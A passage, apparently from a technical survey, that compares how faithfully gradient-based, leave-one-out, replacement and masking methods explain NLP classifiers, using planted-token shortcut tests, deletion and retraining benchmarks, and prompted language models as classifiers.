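The team applied each rule to SST-2, IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and trained a bidirectional LSTM and BERT on every combination of rule and dataset. The models correctly classified at least 99.7% of the texts with planted tokens, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average across the rules, so the planted tokens did not noticeably affect what else the models learned.

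This check is stronger evidence than a deletion test because it does not depend on any explanation method. The model cannot reach nearly 100% without the planted tokens, since the rest of each text is unrelated to its new label. However, the evidence covers only this kind of shortcut, and the team trained each model only once.

### The gradient norm on BERT, gradient × input on the LSTM

The main measure was precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. It covers only the top token for a one-token rule and the top two for a two-token rule.

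| Dataset and rule | BERT, gradient norm | BERT, gradient × input | LSTM, gradient norm | LSTM, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
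| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Toxic comments, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Toxic comments, token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Toxic comments, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

On BERT, the gradient norm had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine cases. On the LSTM, its precision was usually near 0.5 for rules with two tokens, which suggests that it found one and missed the other. The mean rank at which a method has found all the planted tokens is consistent with this. For the LSTM on SST-2, the mean rank was 11 for the token in context and 15 for the ordered pair, compared with 2 for BERT. The precision of 0.37 on toxic comments looks less serious by this measure, because the mean rank was 2, so the method typically placed the token near the top, though often not first.

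Gradient × input worked well on the LSTM for single tokens, but its precision on IMDB fell from 1.00 to 0.35 for the token in context. Testing only single tokens would have made it look far more reliable. *Shortcuts* recommends using the gradient norm to check BERT for simple word patterns.

The signed mean of the plain gradient had a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46 on BERT. This had practical consequences, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021), citing Atanasova and colleagues, used the signed mean to search for single-token shortcuts in SST and found only 12% to 13% of them. If Atanasova and colleagues did average absolute values, the two studies used the same name for rankings that behave very differently.

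### A large score with the wrong sign

For BERT on SST-2 with a single token, gradient × input had a precision of 0.29 and a mean rank of 17. The token therefore came first in 29% of the sentences, and its average rank in the others must have been

$$\frac{17 - 0.29 \times 1}{0.71} \approx 23.5$$

SST-2 sentences average about 20 words, or somewhat more tokens when BERT splits rare words. When the planted token did not rank first, it usually ranked close to last. Gradient × input thus seems to have given it a large score in most sentences, but often with the wrong sign. The signed mean of the plain gradient shows the same pattern, with a precision of 0.43 and a mean rank of 13, which implies an average rank of 22 when the token was not first.

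Choosing the wrong class in the code could also reverse signs, but the same formula reached 1.00 on the LSTM. A simple test of this interpretation would be to rank the tokens by the absolute value of gradient × input. If the planted token moved to the top, the problem would be the sign.

The protocol also gives unsigned methods an advantage. A planted token always supports the predicted class, so the gradient norm loses nothing by ignoring the sign. It could still fail to distinguish words that support a prediction from words that oppose it, as it did on Arras and colleagues' misclassified sentences. Every test text also contains a working rule, so the results cannot show how often the gradient norm highlights a planted token that has no effect. The ordinary texts with a lone "zeroa" would be a good way to check this.

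### Why probability and logit gave the same result

*Shortcuts* calculated the plain gradient and gradient × input on both the logit and the probability, and the choice made practically no difference. All its datasets have two classes, so, as proved earlier, the two gradients differ only by the factor $p(1-p)$, which is the same for every token in a text. The signed mean did differ slightly on BERT, with 0.41 for the logit and 0.43 for the probability on single-token SST-2. Rounding may be the reason, because the factor is nearly zero when the model is almost certain.

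The ranking from integrated gradients did change, because the factor varies along the integration path. For BERT on SST-2, with a single planted token and a mask token as the reference input, the method's precision was 0.71 using the logit and 0.48 using the probability. In the other study, which used tweets with three classes, the choice between logit and probability could also have changed the plain gradient's ranking.

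### Layer normalisation as a possible cause

The team suggests that residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, make BERT's gradients less noisy. This might explain why the gradient norm works well, but not why gradient × input fails. Layer normalisation could explain both. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, analyse this operation, which subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

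$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Doubling all the inputs doubles the numerator and almost doubles the denominator, so the output hardly changes. The derivative in the direction of the input is therefore close to zero, and this derivative equals the sum of the gradient × input scores. Ali and colleagues prove that the sum of the scores before normalisation equals the sum after normalisation times $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x))$. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, about one part in 100,000 of the sum remains.

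A simpler function that only divides a vector by its length behaves the same way. It turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the first output is (0.128, −0.096), and its dot product with (3, 4) is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0. The length of the gradient is 0.16, so the gradient norm still shows that the output depends on the input.

BERT adds a vector for the word, one for its position and one for the segment of text it belongs to, and then normalises the 768 components of the sum. The consequences for gradient × input depend on which vector one uses:

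- With the sum of the three vectors, every token's score is almost zero, and rounding errors could decide the ranking.
- With the word's vector alone, its score is almost exactly the negative of the combined score of the position and segment vectors. A token to which the model is very sensitive would often get a large score, but the sign would depend on where the token stands as well as on what it is.
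- With the vector after normalisation, the argument does not apply to this first step, though BERT normalises again in every layer.

Using the word's vector alone would fit the planted tokens' tendency to rank either first or near last. This is an inference because *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* does not specify whether the team took its gradients before or after the first normalisation. The team's visualisation software, LIT, does not settle the matter either, since each model's code has to compute the gradients itself, according to LIT's *Components and Features*.

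Gradient × input can be informative on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. Ali and colleagues started with texts made entirely of unknown tokens, restored the original tokens in order of importance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. On SST-2, gradient × input scored 0.847, compared with 0.664 for random importance scores. Treating the denominator of layer normalisation as a constant when calculating the gradient raised the score to 0.907. Treating the attention weights as constants instead raised it only to 0.855, and doing both gave 0.908. Normalisation therefore caused most of the loss that these changes could avoid.

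### Recurrent networks and transformers in another test

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) found that, for networks that predict the next word, gradient × input worked better on transformers and the gradient norm worked better on LSTMs, the opposite of what the results with planted tokens might suggest. They gave each network the beginning of a sentence and had it predict a grammatical feature of the next word, such as whether a verb is singular or plural. An explanation passed if the noun with the highest score matched the prediction. In "the consultant that loves the parents", for example, "consultant" should outrank "parents" if the network predicts a singular verb.

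| Test | LSTM, gradient × input | Transformer, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Verb number, natural text | 45.2% | 55.1% |
| Verb number, constructed sentences | 30.4% | 72.3% |
| Pronoun gender, natural text | 28.8% | 67.4% |
| Pronoun gender, constructed sentences | 40.3% | 78.1% |

Random scores would pass about half the time, so gradient × input did worse than chance on the LSTM and better than chance on the transformer. In preliminary tests, the gradient norm did much worse than gradient × input, probably because the test requires a sign. The norm has no sign, so it can't distinguish "consultant" from "parents", which influence the verb in opposite directions. This problem doesn't arise with a planted token, because there is no such opposing word.

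The networks also differed in depth. Ding and Koehn used an LSTM with three layers and a transformer with 16, while *Shortcuts* used an LSTM with one layer and a BERT with 12. Averaging gradient × input over 30 copies of the text with random noise in the embeddings raised the pass rate of Ding and Koehn's LSTM on constructed verb sentences from 30.4% to 95.0%. The LSTM had evidently learned which noun matters, but the gradient at a single point often failed to show this. Ding and Koehn warn that results from small networks do not simply carry over to larger ones, and recommend that researchers validate a method on the model they want to explain.

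### What leave-one-out should find

The *Shortcuts* team did not test leave-one-out, but its results on this task are fairly easy to predict. Suppose the rest of a review contributes $r$ to the logit difference and two planted tokens with gates $a$ and $b$ add 8 if both are present:

$$s = r + 8ab$$

If the review contradicts the planted label, say with $r = -3$, the full text has a confidence of 0.993, and deleting either planted token reduces it to 0.047. If the review supports the label, with $r = 3$, deleting either token only reduces the confidence from nearly 1 to 0.953, but this is still a much larger drop than the 0.0003 from deleting a word like "charming" that contributes 3. Leave-one-out would rank both planted tokens first in either case, so it should do well even on the two-token rules where gradient × input often failed.

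Deletion also creates few out-of-distribution inputs here. Removing a single planted token leaves an ordinary review, and removing one of a pair leaves a review with a lone special token, a kind of input the models had seen in training.

Leave-one-out could fail if the rule caps the logit difference instead of adding to what the rest of the text contributes. A very favourable review might already produce a logit difference of 8, and if the planted tokens left it there, deleting one would change nothing. Long IMDB reviews seem most likely to cause this problem. The team also tried texts in which the rule always contradicts the original label and got very similar results for its own methods. On those texts, deleting a planted token should nearly always reverse the prediction.

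Of the methods the team tested, LIME with deleted tokens is the closest to leave-one-out. With 3,000 altered copies of each text, its precision on BERT was 0.94 to 1.00 for single tokens but only 0.58 to 0.78 for rules with two tokens. The lower figures probably don't apply to leave-one-out. LIME deletes random sets of words, so if each word has an even chance of staying, both planted tokens remain in only a quarter of the copies. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time, so when it removes one planted token, the other is still there.

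Planting the same single token twice would be a harder test for leave-one-out. The copies would be redundant, so both could rank below ordinary words.

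## What to put in place of a removed word

Deleting a planted token leaves the kind of text the classifier was trained on, but deleting a word from an ordinary sentence often leaves text nobody would write. The classifier's confidence may fall for that reason alone. The two main proposed remedies are to fill the gap with words that are likely under a language model and to train the classifier on texts with missing words.

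### The out-of-distribution objection

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, use the sentence "It's a masterpiece" to illustrate the problem with deleting words. Suppose a sentiment classifier treats ungrammatical text as negative. It would label the full sentence positive but "It's a ." and "It's masterpiece." negative, so every word seems to support the positive label. In a negative review, deletions look harmless because the broken grammar pushes the classifier towards the negative label.

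The fall in confidence thus has two parts. If $f^*$ is the confidence the classifier would have if it knew only that a word was missing, then

$$f(x) - f(x_{-i}) = \big[f(x) - f^*\big] + \big[f^* - f(x_{-i})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the word, and the second is the effect of the odd input. An ordinary classifier has no value for $f^*$ because it was never trained on text with gaps, so each remedy supplies one.

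Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) measured how removing words changes BERT's vector representation of a text in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*. From 10,000 Wikipedia passages, they removed either one random sentence or the same number of random words. They then calculated the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered passages' vectors, which is the least average movement that turns one set of vectors into the other. The distance was 8.6 after removing words and 4.1 after removing a sentence. In a second experiment, they removed only five words, and a separate classifier still detected the change from the vectors more reliably than it detected a missing sentence.

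This supports the objection for methods like LIME, which delete many words at once. It is weaker evidence against leave-one-out, which deletes only one. A shift in the representation also does not show how much the confidence changes. Occlusion's failure on the subtraction networks shows actual harm, but those networks had unusually rigid inputs.

### Averaging over likely replacements

Kim and colleagues and Harbecke and Alt proposed the same remedy in 2020. They put BERT's mask symbol in place of the word and let BERT estimate how likely every other word is in that position. The classifier then reads the sentence with each candidate in turn, and the average of its confidences, weighted by likelihood, stands in for $f^*$:

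$$\bar f(x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(y \mid x_{-i}, w)$$

Here $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ is BERT's probability for the word $w$, and $f(y \mid x_{-i}, w)$ is the classifier's confidence when $w$ fills the gap. With invented numbers, the calculation for "masterpiece" might look like this:

| Word in the gap | Likelihood | Confidence in "positive" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| classic | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.490 |
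| comedy | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| failure | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Average | | | 0.704 |

If the classifier's confidence on the full sentence is 0.99, "masterpiece" scores 0.286. With plain deletion, the word would score 0.89 if the classifier's confidence on "It's a ." were 0.10.

Harbecke and Alt subtract the average confidence with replacement words from the original confidence. Kim and colleagues convert both numbers to base-2 log-odds before subtracting. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so they skip candidates with a likelihood of 0.00001 or less and rescale the likelihoods of the rest. In their example, "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with "not" would cut the classifier's confidence to 0.457. But "not" has a likelihood of only 0.002 there, so it barely affects the comma's score.

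Kim and colleagues reported that neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with replacement and 0.175 with occlusion, but replacement may simply produce smaller scores for all words. They also found that, in correctly classified positive sentences, 72% of the words labelled positive in SST were among the ten highest-scoring words with replacement, compared with 64% with occlusion. Ten words are about half of an average SST sentence, so even random scores would do fairly well. For occlusion, they inserted BERT's padding token, which normally fills up short texts in a batch. They call this "zero" because the token is number zero in the vocabulary, but its embedding need not be a zero vector.

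Replacing a word measures its effect relative to likely alternatives rather than to its absence. Harbecke and Alt show this with the negative SST sentence "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Deleting "forced" hardly changes a RoBERTa classifier's output, but replacement gives the word a high score. The classifier's confidence in "negative" stayed very high when BERT's replacement was "cold" or "old", but fell below 0.001 when it was "warm" or "beautiful", even though the sentence still contained "thoroughly condescending". Much of the score for "forced" therefore comes from the effect of positive words that were never in the sentence.

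Scores from replacement and deletion had an average correlation of 0.52 on SST-2, so the choice between them considerably changes the map. The correlation was only 0.25 on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, so a classifier for that task should react to the resulting error. Harbecke and Alt did not test which scores were more faithful.

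### Each method wins the test that resembles it

Kim and colleagues ran such a test, and replacement had the best score. They altered up to 20% of each text's tokens in order of importance, filling each gap with a word from BERT to keep the text natural. They then measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence, where lower is better. Replacement scored 0.4972 on SST-2, compared with 0.5170 for inserting the unknown token and 0.5284 for the padding token.

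Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, suspected that the test favoured replacement because both the test and the replacement method used BERT to fill gaps. They repeated the test on BERT classifiers and added leave-one-out by deletion and a test that deletes the words without filling the gaps, both of which Kim and colleagues had left out.

| Dataset and test | Replacement | Padding token | Unknown token | Plain deletion |
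|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, gaps filled by BERT | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| e-SNLI, gaps filled by BERT | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |

On both datasets, replacement ranked first when the test used BERT to fill the gaps. When the test deleted words instead, plain deletion ranked first and replacement ranked last. On SST-2, the same two methods ranked first when RoBERTa suggested the words instead of BERT.

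Ju and colleagues described this circularity, and here each of the two methods has a test that favours it. A deletion test can show that a method predicts the effects of one kind of alteration, but it can't establish which kind of alteration is right. Pham and colleagues point out that the same bias affects sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two common measures based on keeping or removing the top-ranked words.

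They used a version of replacement that needs less computation because it considers only BERT's ten most likely words, which cover 81% of the probability on SST-2. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of the full version. The full version did slightly better than the shortcut when BERT filled the gaps (0.4824) and slightly worse when the test deleted words (0.4783), so the shortcut does not explain the reversal.

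### Removing words and retraining

A remove-and-retrain test avoids showing a classifier texts unlike those it was trained on. Researchers remove the highest-scoring words from every training and test example, train new classifiers on the remaining text, and measure their accuracy. If the scores picked out informative words, the new classifiers should do badly. Pham and colleagues trained five classifiers for each condition on SST-2, where accuracy with all words present was 92.62%.

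| Words removed | Plain leave-one-out | Replacement | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.59% | 76.22% | 89.22% |
| 20% | 68.94% | 70.07% | 87.75% |
| 30% | 67.89% | 66.54% | 85.62% |

Deletion and replacement both found informative words far better than chance. The difference between them had a p-value of 0.037, but Pham and colleagues made six such comparisons, including three in which BERT filled the gaps before retraining. If the methods were equally good, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be roughly one in five. The experiment therefore shows no advantage for replacement, but it doesn't establish that deletion is better.

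One problem with retraining is that the new classifiers are different models from the one that the scores explain, and they may learn to use words that the original ignored. Another is that the removal can reveal the label, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) warn in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. Suppose a review calls a film "slow but charming". The words that support the label are removed first, so "charming" disappears if the label is positive and "slow" disappears if it is negative. A new classifier could then learn that leftover criticism indicates a positive review. This might explain an odd result for LIME in Pham and colleagues' test, where accuracy rose from 75.30% to 77.45% as the share of removed words increased from 20% to 30%.

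Pham and colleagues also compared the maps with words that people had marked as important. On SST, the overlap (words marked by both, divided by words marked by either) was 0.2756 for plain leave-one-out and 0.2377 for replacement. Leave-one-out found more of the words people had marked, with a recall of 0.61 compared with 0.52, but replacement had slightly higher precision, 0.51 compared with 0.48. This comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

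### Why predictable words score near zero

One SST review calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". When Pham and colleagues masked "stepping", BERT put the original word back with a probability of 0.9793. The average over replacements therefore consists almost entirely of the original sentence. If $q$ is the likelihood of the original word and $f_{\text{other}}$ is the average confidence over all other candidates, then

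$$f(x) - \bar f(x_{-i}) = f(x) - \big[q f(x) + (1-q) f_{\text{other}}\big] = (1-q)\big(f(x) - f_{\text{other}}\big)$$

"Stepping" has a likelihood $q$ of 0.9793, so $1-q$ is 0.0207. Two confidences can differ by at most 1, so the word's score must lie between −0.0207 and 0.0207, however much the classifier relies on it. "Stone" has a likelihood of 0.9760, so its score is limited to between −0.0240 and 0.0240, even though the two words together make up the compliment.

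BERT's first guess matched the original word for 49% of the tokens in SST and 41% of those that people had highlighted. The average likelihood of these correct guesses was 0.82, which limits the score to about 0.18. On MultiRC, a question-answering dataset with much longer texts, BERT guessed 65% of the tokens correctly, and replacing words with BERT's guesses found only 6% of the human highlights, while leave-one-out found 29%.

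Pham and colleagues present the ceiling as a consequence of the method's design, but it strictly applies only to differences in probability, the version Harbecke and Alt use. Kim and colleagues' log-odds can magnify small differences when the classifier is very confident. Suppose that the other candidates for "stepping" would lower the average confidence to 0.1:

| Confidence, full sentence | Average over replacements | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds |
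|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.012 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.019 | 4.32 |

A score of 4.32 would be high on their scale, but "stepping" scored near zero, probably because alternatives such as "a good rolling stone" leave the review positive.

Pham and colleagues base a second argument on giving the classifier's last layer random weights. The scores of predictable words stayed near zero, which fits the formula. Across all words in SST-2, 71% of leave-one-out scores changed sign, compared with 62% for replacement, which they interpret as leave-one-out responding better to the change. But about half the scores would change sign if the old and new scores were unrelated, so a higher figure is not necessarily better.

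Whether the low scores are a flaw depends on what the map is for. Harbecke and Alt describe a word's score as the value of the information it adds, and "stepping" adds little for a reader who has seen the rest of the sentence. The scores would mislead a developer who wants to know which words the classifier relies on, because its output may depend on "stepping" even though BERT can predict the word.

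### Does deleting one word do any harm?

Pham and colleagues explain their results partly by arguing that deleting a single token does not make the text odd enough to call for a realistic replacement. Such deletions lowered classifier accuracy by only 3.52 points on SST (from 87.83%), 4.92 points on e-SNLI, and 1.10 points on MultiRC.

The conclusion does not follow from accuracy alone, because accuracy changes only when a prediction flips, while leave-one-out measures every change in confidence. Suppose a classifier gives "a charming little film" a logit difference of 4 in favour of "positive", and "charming" accounts for 2 of it. "Film" expresses no opinion, but deleting it leaves an unfinished phrase, which lowers the logit difference by 2.5.

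| Input | Logit difference | Confidence | Score of the deleted word |
|---|---|---|---|
| a charming little film | 4 | 0.982 | |
| a little film | 2 | 0.881 | 0.101 |
| a charming little | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.164 |

Both shortened phrases keep the positive label, so accuracy does not fall, yet "film" ranks above "charming". Similarly, replacing the comma in Kim and colleagues' example lowered the confidence by 0.089 without changing the label.

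Oddness distorts the ranking when some deletions are odder than others. This is likely, because a sentence can usually do without an adjective but not without its main noun or verb. If every deletion were equally odd, and so lowered the logit difference between two classes by the same amount, the words would stay in the same order. One could check for the distortion by deleting neutral adjectives and neutral main nouns or verbs, then comparing how far the confidence falls.

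SST may also be a favourable dataset for deletion, because Pham and colleagues trained their classifier on about 70,000 labelled phrases and sentences. The classifier had therefore seen many fragments, though not sentences with a word missing from the middle. The results on e-SNLI are useful support because that dataset has no labelled phrases.

Pham and colleagues' results on LIME help show when replacing removed words is worthwhile. LIME deletes about half the words in each altered copy, which lowered accuracy on SST by 16.38 points. When the researchers had BERT fill the gaps, the words with the highest LIME scores were more informative. Retraining without the top 20% gave an accuracy of 72.22%, lower than the 75.30% for ordinary LIME. Agreement with human highlights did not improve.

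### Explanations that depend on the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree with the objection but reject the usual reason for it. They argue that the fall in confidence is unambiguous for a single trained classifier, because removing the word changed that classifier's output. Training on the shortened sentence would have produced a different classifier.

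They object instead that the output on such inputs depends on things nobody expects an explanation to reflect. Suppose a BERT classifier is trained to label single words, and the explanation replaces the word with the mask token. A word's score is then the classifier's confidence on that word minus its confidence on the mask token alone. The mask token alone never appeared as an input during fine-tuning, so the output for it depends largely on the initial weights, the order of the training examples and technical settings. Two runs that differ only in the random seed might both give "charming" a confidence of 0.98 but give the mask token 0.50 and 0.90. The word would score 0.48 in one run and 0.08 in the other, although both runs learned the same thing about it.

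Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey something different from what people think they convey. People expect an importance score to reflect what the classifier learned about a word from data. The argument is convincing for the mask token, since a classifier's response to a symbol that never appears in use gives little evidence of how it processes real reviews. It applies less to deletion, because the remaining text, such as "a film", resembles real text. Hase and colleagues did not measure how much importance scores vary between seeds, so the size of the effect in ordinary sentences is unknown.

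As a remedy, they include incomplete texts in training. For each example in a batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on full texts by 0.7 points on average.

### Five ways to remove words

Hase and colleagues also compared reference inputs. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and SNLI with ten random seeds each, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways:

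| Method | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, but no other token can attend to the removed ones |
| Mask token | The mask symbol in each gap |
| Deletion | A shorter text |
| Zero vector | An embedding of zeros in each gap |
| Language model | Texts with the gaps filled by BERT, whose outputs it averages |

Accuracy was treated as a sign of how familiar the altered texts were to the classifier, since every method removed the same tokens. Using the attention mask or the mask token gave the highest accuracy. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token. For RoBERTa on SST-2, it was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with the attention mask. Filling the gaps with BERT's predictions regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

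That last result is surprising because replacement was meant to produce realistic text. The likely reason is that BERT has little context when many words are missing, so it may add sentiment that contradicts the label. Accuracy then falls even though the text reads well, which suggests that accuracy is an imperfect measure of familiarity. Even the lightest condition removes about four words from an SST sentence, so the ranking may not hold for leave-one-out, which removes only one.

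The good result for the mask token is also somewhat surprising. Kim and colleagues had excluded the token because classifiers never see it during fine-tuning, but BERT and RoBERTa see it throughout pretraining and may retain some of what they learned.

Training the classifier on incomplete texts raised its accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the methods of removing words. The largest remaining difference was 2.23 points, between the attention mask and zero vectors with 80% of tokens removed.

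The training also reduced overconfidence on fragments. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that preserve a prediction. Average confidence on the best sets was 1.5 points higher than on the full text with ordinary classifiers, and 15.4 points lower with the retrained ones.

More recent studies show how much a poor reference input can distort a test. *OmniTrace* (2026) studies models that process text, images, audio and video. Replacing a random text passage with copies of the average embedding increased the model's loss by 1.70 nats per token, regardless of the passage, which made each output token about 5.5 times less likely on average. Replacing it with blank tokens increased the loss by only 0.03 nats per token. The test with average embeddings therefore measured the damage from the replacement and almost nothing about the passage.

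The point in the network where the word is removed also matters. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compares deleting the most influential word in an utterance before BERT reads the text with hiding the word's position after BERT has processed it. Over 728 comparisons, the two methods' effects on the predicted class's probability agreed only weakly. After BERT processes a sentence, the vectors of the remaining words contain information about the hidden word, so hiding its position does not fully remove it.

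### Training with masks and measuring faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues took the idea of training on incomplete texts further, so that a deletion test could use the classifier itself and would not need retraining. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets as follows:

1. Leave half of each batch unchanged.
2. For every text in the other half, pick a share between 0% and 100% at random and mask about that share of its tokens.
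3. Choose the best version of the classifier using both complete and masked validation texts.

On average, the new classifiers were no less accurate than ordinary ones on complete texts, though training them took roughly twice as long. When every token was masked, they did about as well as always guessing the most common class, which is the best that could be expected, while ordinary classifiers did worse.

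Madsen and colleagues then checked whether masked test texts were still unusual inputs for the classifier. For each number in RoBERTa's hidden layers, they recorded its range over masked validation texts and calculated how unusual its value was for a test text. They combined the results into one statistical test, which masked texts consistently passed only when the classifier had been trained with masks. Such a test can reveal a problem, but passing it doesn't prove that none exists.

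To measure faithfulness, Madsen and colleagues masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, recalculated the scores on the masked text, masked another 10%, and continued until every token was masked. Recalculating accounts for redundancy, because "delightful" can move to the top once "charming" is masked. They averaged the gap between the accuracy curve for random masking and the curve for the method, then expressed it as a percentage of the gap for an ideal unsigned explanation. Masking by that ideal explanation would lower accuracy to its fully masked level in the first step.

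| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 130.7 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute value | 54.9 | 39.8 |
| Gradient norm | 40.4 | 47.8 |
| Gradient × input, absolute value | 23.5 | 24.7 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −12.2 | −6.2 |

These figures are for the smaller version of RoBERTa, and "leave-one-out" here means replacing one token with the mask token. Signed scores can exceed 100 because masking only the words that support the correct label leaves the words against it, which pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer. With signed leave-one-out on SST-2, accuracy averaged 51.6 points below the random curve. That is an average accuracy of about 30%, compared with 51% from always guessing the more common class.

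Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful. The signed results support this on both sentiment datasets, but the unsigned results are less clear. On IMDB, the gradient norm scored higher than the absolute value of leave-one-out, though the confidence intervals overlap. With the larger RoBERTa, unsigned leave-one-out scored 35.5 on IMDB, compared with 28.9 for a variant of the gradient norm that sums absolute values. Leave-one-out was also slow on long reviews, taking about 25 hours on one GPU for the smaller model, compared with about half an hour for the gradient norm.

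Training with masks makes the altered texts normal inputs for the model, but the test is still biased towards methods that resemble it, such as leave-one-out, which also masks tokens. Recalculating the leave-one-out scores at each step makes the method even more like the test. Madsen and colleagues included a method that searches directly for the masking order that does best on the test, and its score of 187.3 on SST-2 was not far above that of leave-one-out. The gradient norm doesn't have this advantage, so a given score is better evidence of faithfulness for the gradient norm than for leave-one-out.

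On both sentiment datasets, signed gradient × input did worse than random masking, but unsigned gradient × input did better, as one would expect if the size of the score were informative and the sign unreliable. This helps explain the planted-token results, where its scores on BERT seemed to be large but often of the wrong sign. For leave-one-out the sign was very useful, whereas in Atanasova and colleagues' results all signed rankings did worse than unsigned ones. They did not train their classifiers with random masking or recalculate the scores as words were removed, but neither difference has been isolated as the cause.

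Madsen and colleagues could not show how much training with masks improved leave-one-out, because they consider the test invalid for ordinary classifiers. Training with masks, like Feng and colleagues' entropy training, must also be done before deployment. For classifiers already in use, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a lightweight correction that works with any model, as an alternative to replacement, retraining or a new architecture.

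### How the two remedies are related

In theory, training with masks leads to the same quantity as averaging over replacements. A classifier that learned perfectly from masked texts would output the true probability of the label given the visible words. By the rules of probability, this equals

$$P(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_w P(w \mid x_{-i})\, P(y \mid x_{-i}, w)$$

This is Kim and colleagues' average, except that the classifier learns it from labelled texts and does not need a separate language model. A perfectly trained classifier would therefore also give "stepping" a score near zero, since it could infer the word from "stone". A real classifier only approximates this, and may be worse than BERT at guessing missing words. Even so, the low scores that Pham and colleagues criticise arise whenever we define a word's effect as the effect of not knowing it, with or without replacement.

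Deletion does not approximate this quantity, because nothing in the shorter sentence shows that a word is missing. "A film" is a complete phrase, and a good classifier should judge it as one. In "a [blank] film", the masked word could be praise or criticism, so the classifier should divide its probability between the positive and negative classes. Deletion is therefore the natural choice for finding out what the classifier would have done with the shorter text, and masking for finding out how much information it got from the word.

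Masking only works this way if the model has been trained to interpret the mask. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), models that predict the next token have no trained state for an absent word, so zero embeddings and padding tokens are out-of-distribution inputs for them. The model in that study was trained to predict masked tokens at every position, which gives its mask token a meaning. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), however, inserts a mask token into the prompts of large language models on the assumption that it adds no out-of-distribution artefacts. Whether that is true depends on how each model was trained. A developer can get a first indication by masking words that should not matter and checking whether the output stays the same.

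## Large language models used as classifiers

A prompted language model classifies the sentiment of a review by predicting the next token after an instruction and the review. It has no output layer for sentiment, so the developer uses the probability of a label token such as "positive" as the confidence. Leave-one-out and gradient saliency still work on such a model, but the developer has to choose which probability to explain and which tokens to score.

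### Which probability to explain

A language model's softmax covers its whole vocabulary, so some of the probability goes to tokens that are not labels, such as "The" at the start of a longer answer. Eshuijs and colleagues excluded these tokens by applying softmax only to their two answer letters. With the labels "positive" and "negative", the confidence becomes

$$c = \frac{p_{\text{pos}}}{p_{\text{pos}} + p_{\text{neg}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}})$$

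This choice can change which word ranks first, as an invented example shows:

| Input | "positive" | "negative" | Other tokens | Confidence between the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.968 |
| Without word A | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.968 |
| Without word B | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.726 |

Leave-one-out gives A a score of 0.30 and B a score of 0.15 when it uses the probability of "positive" over the whole vocabulary. The scores are zero for A and 0.242 for B when it uses the probability of "positive" between the two labels. The two-label probability better explains the classification, because deleting A only makes the model more likely to phrase its answer differently. It also depends only on the difference between the two labels' logits, so the earlier proofs about two-class rankings apply to it.

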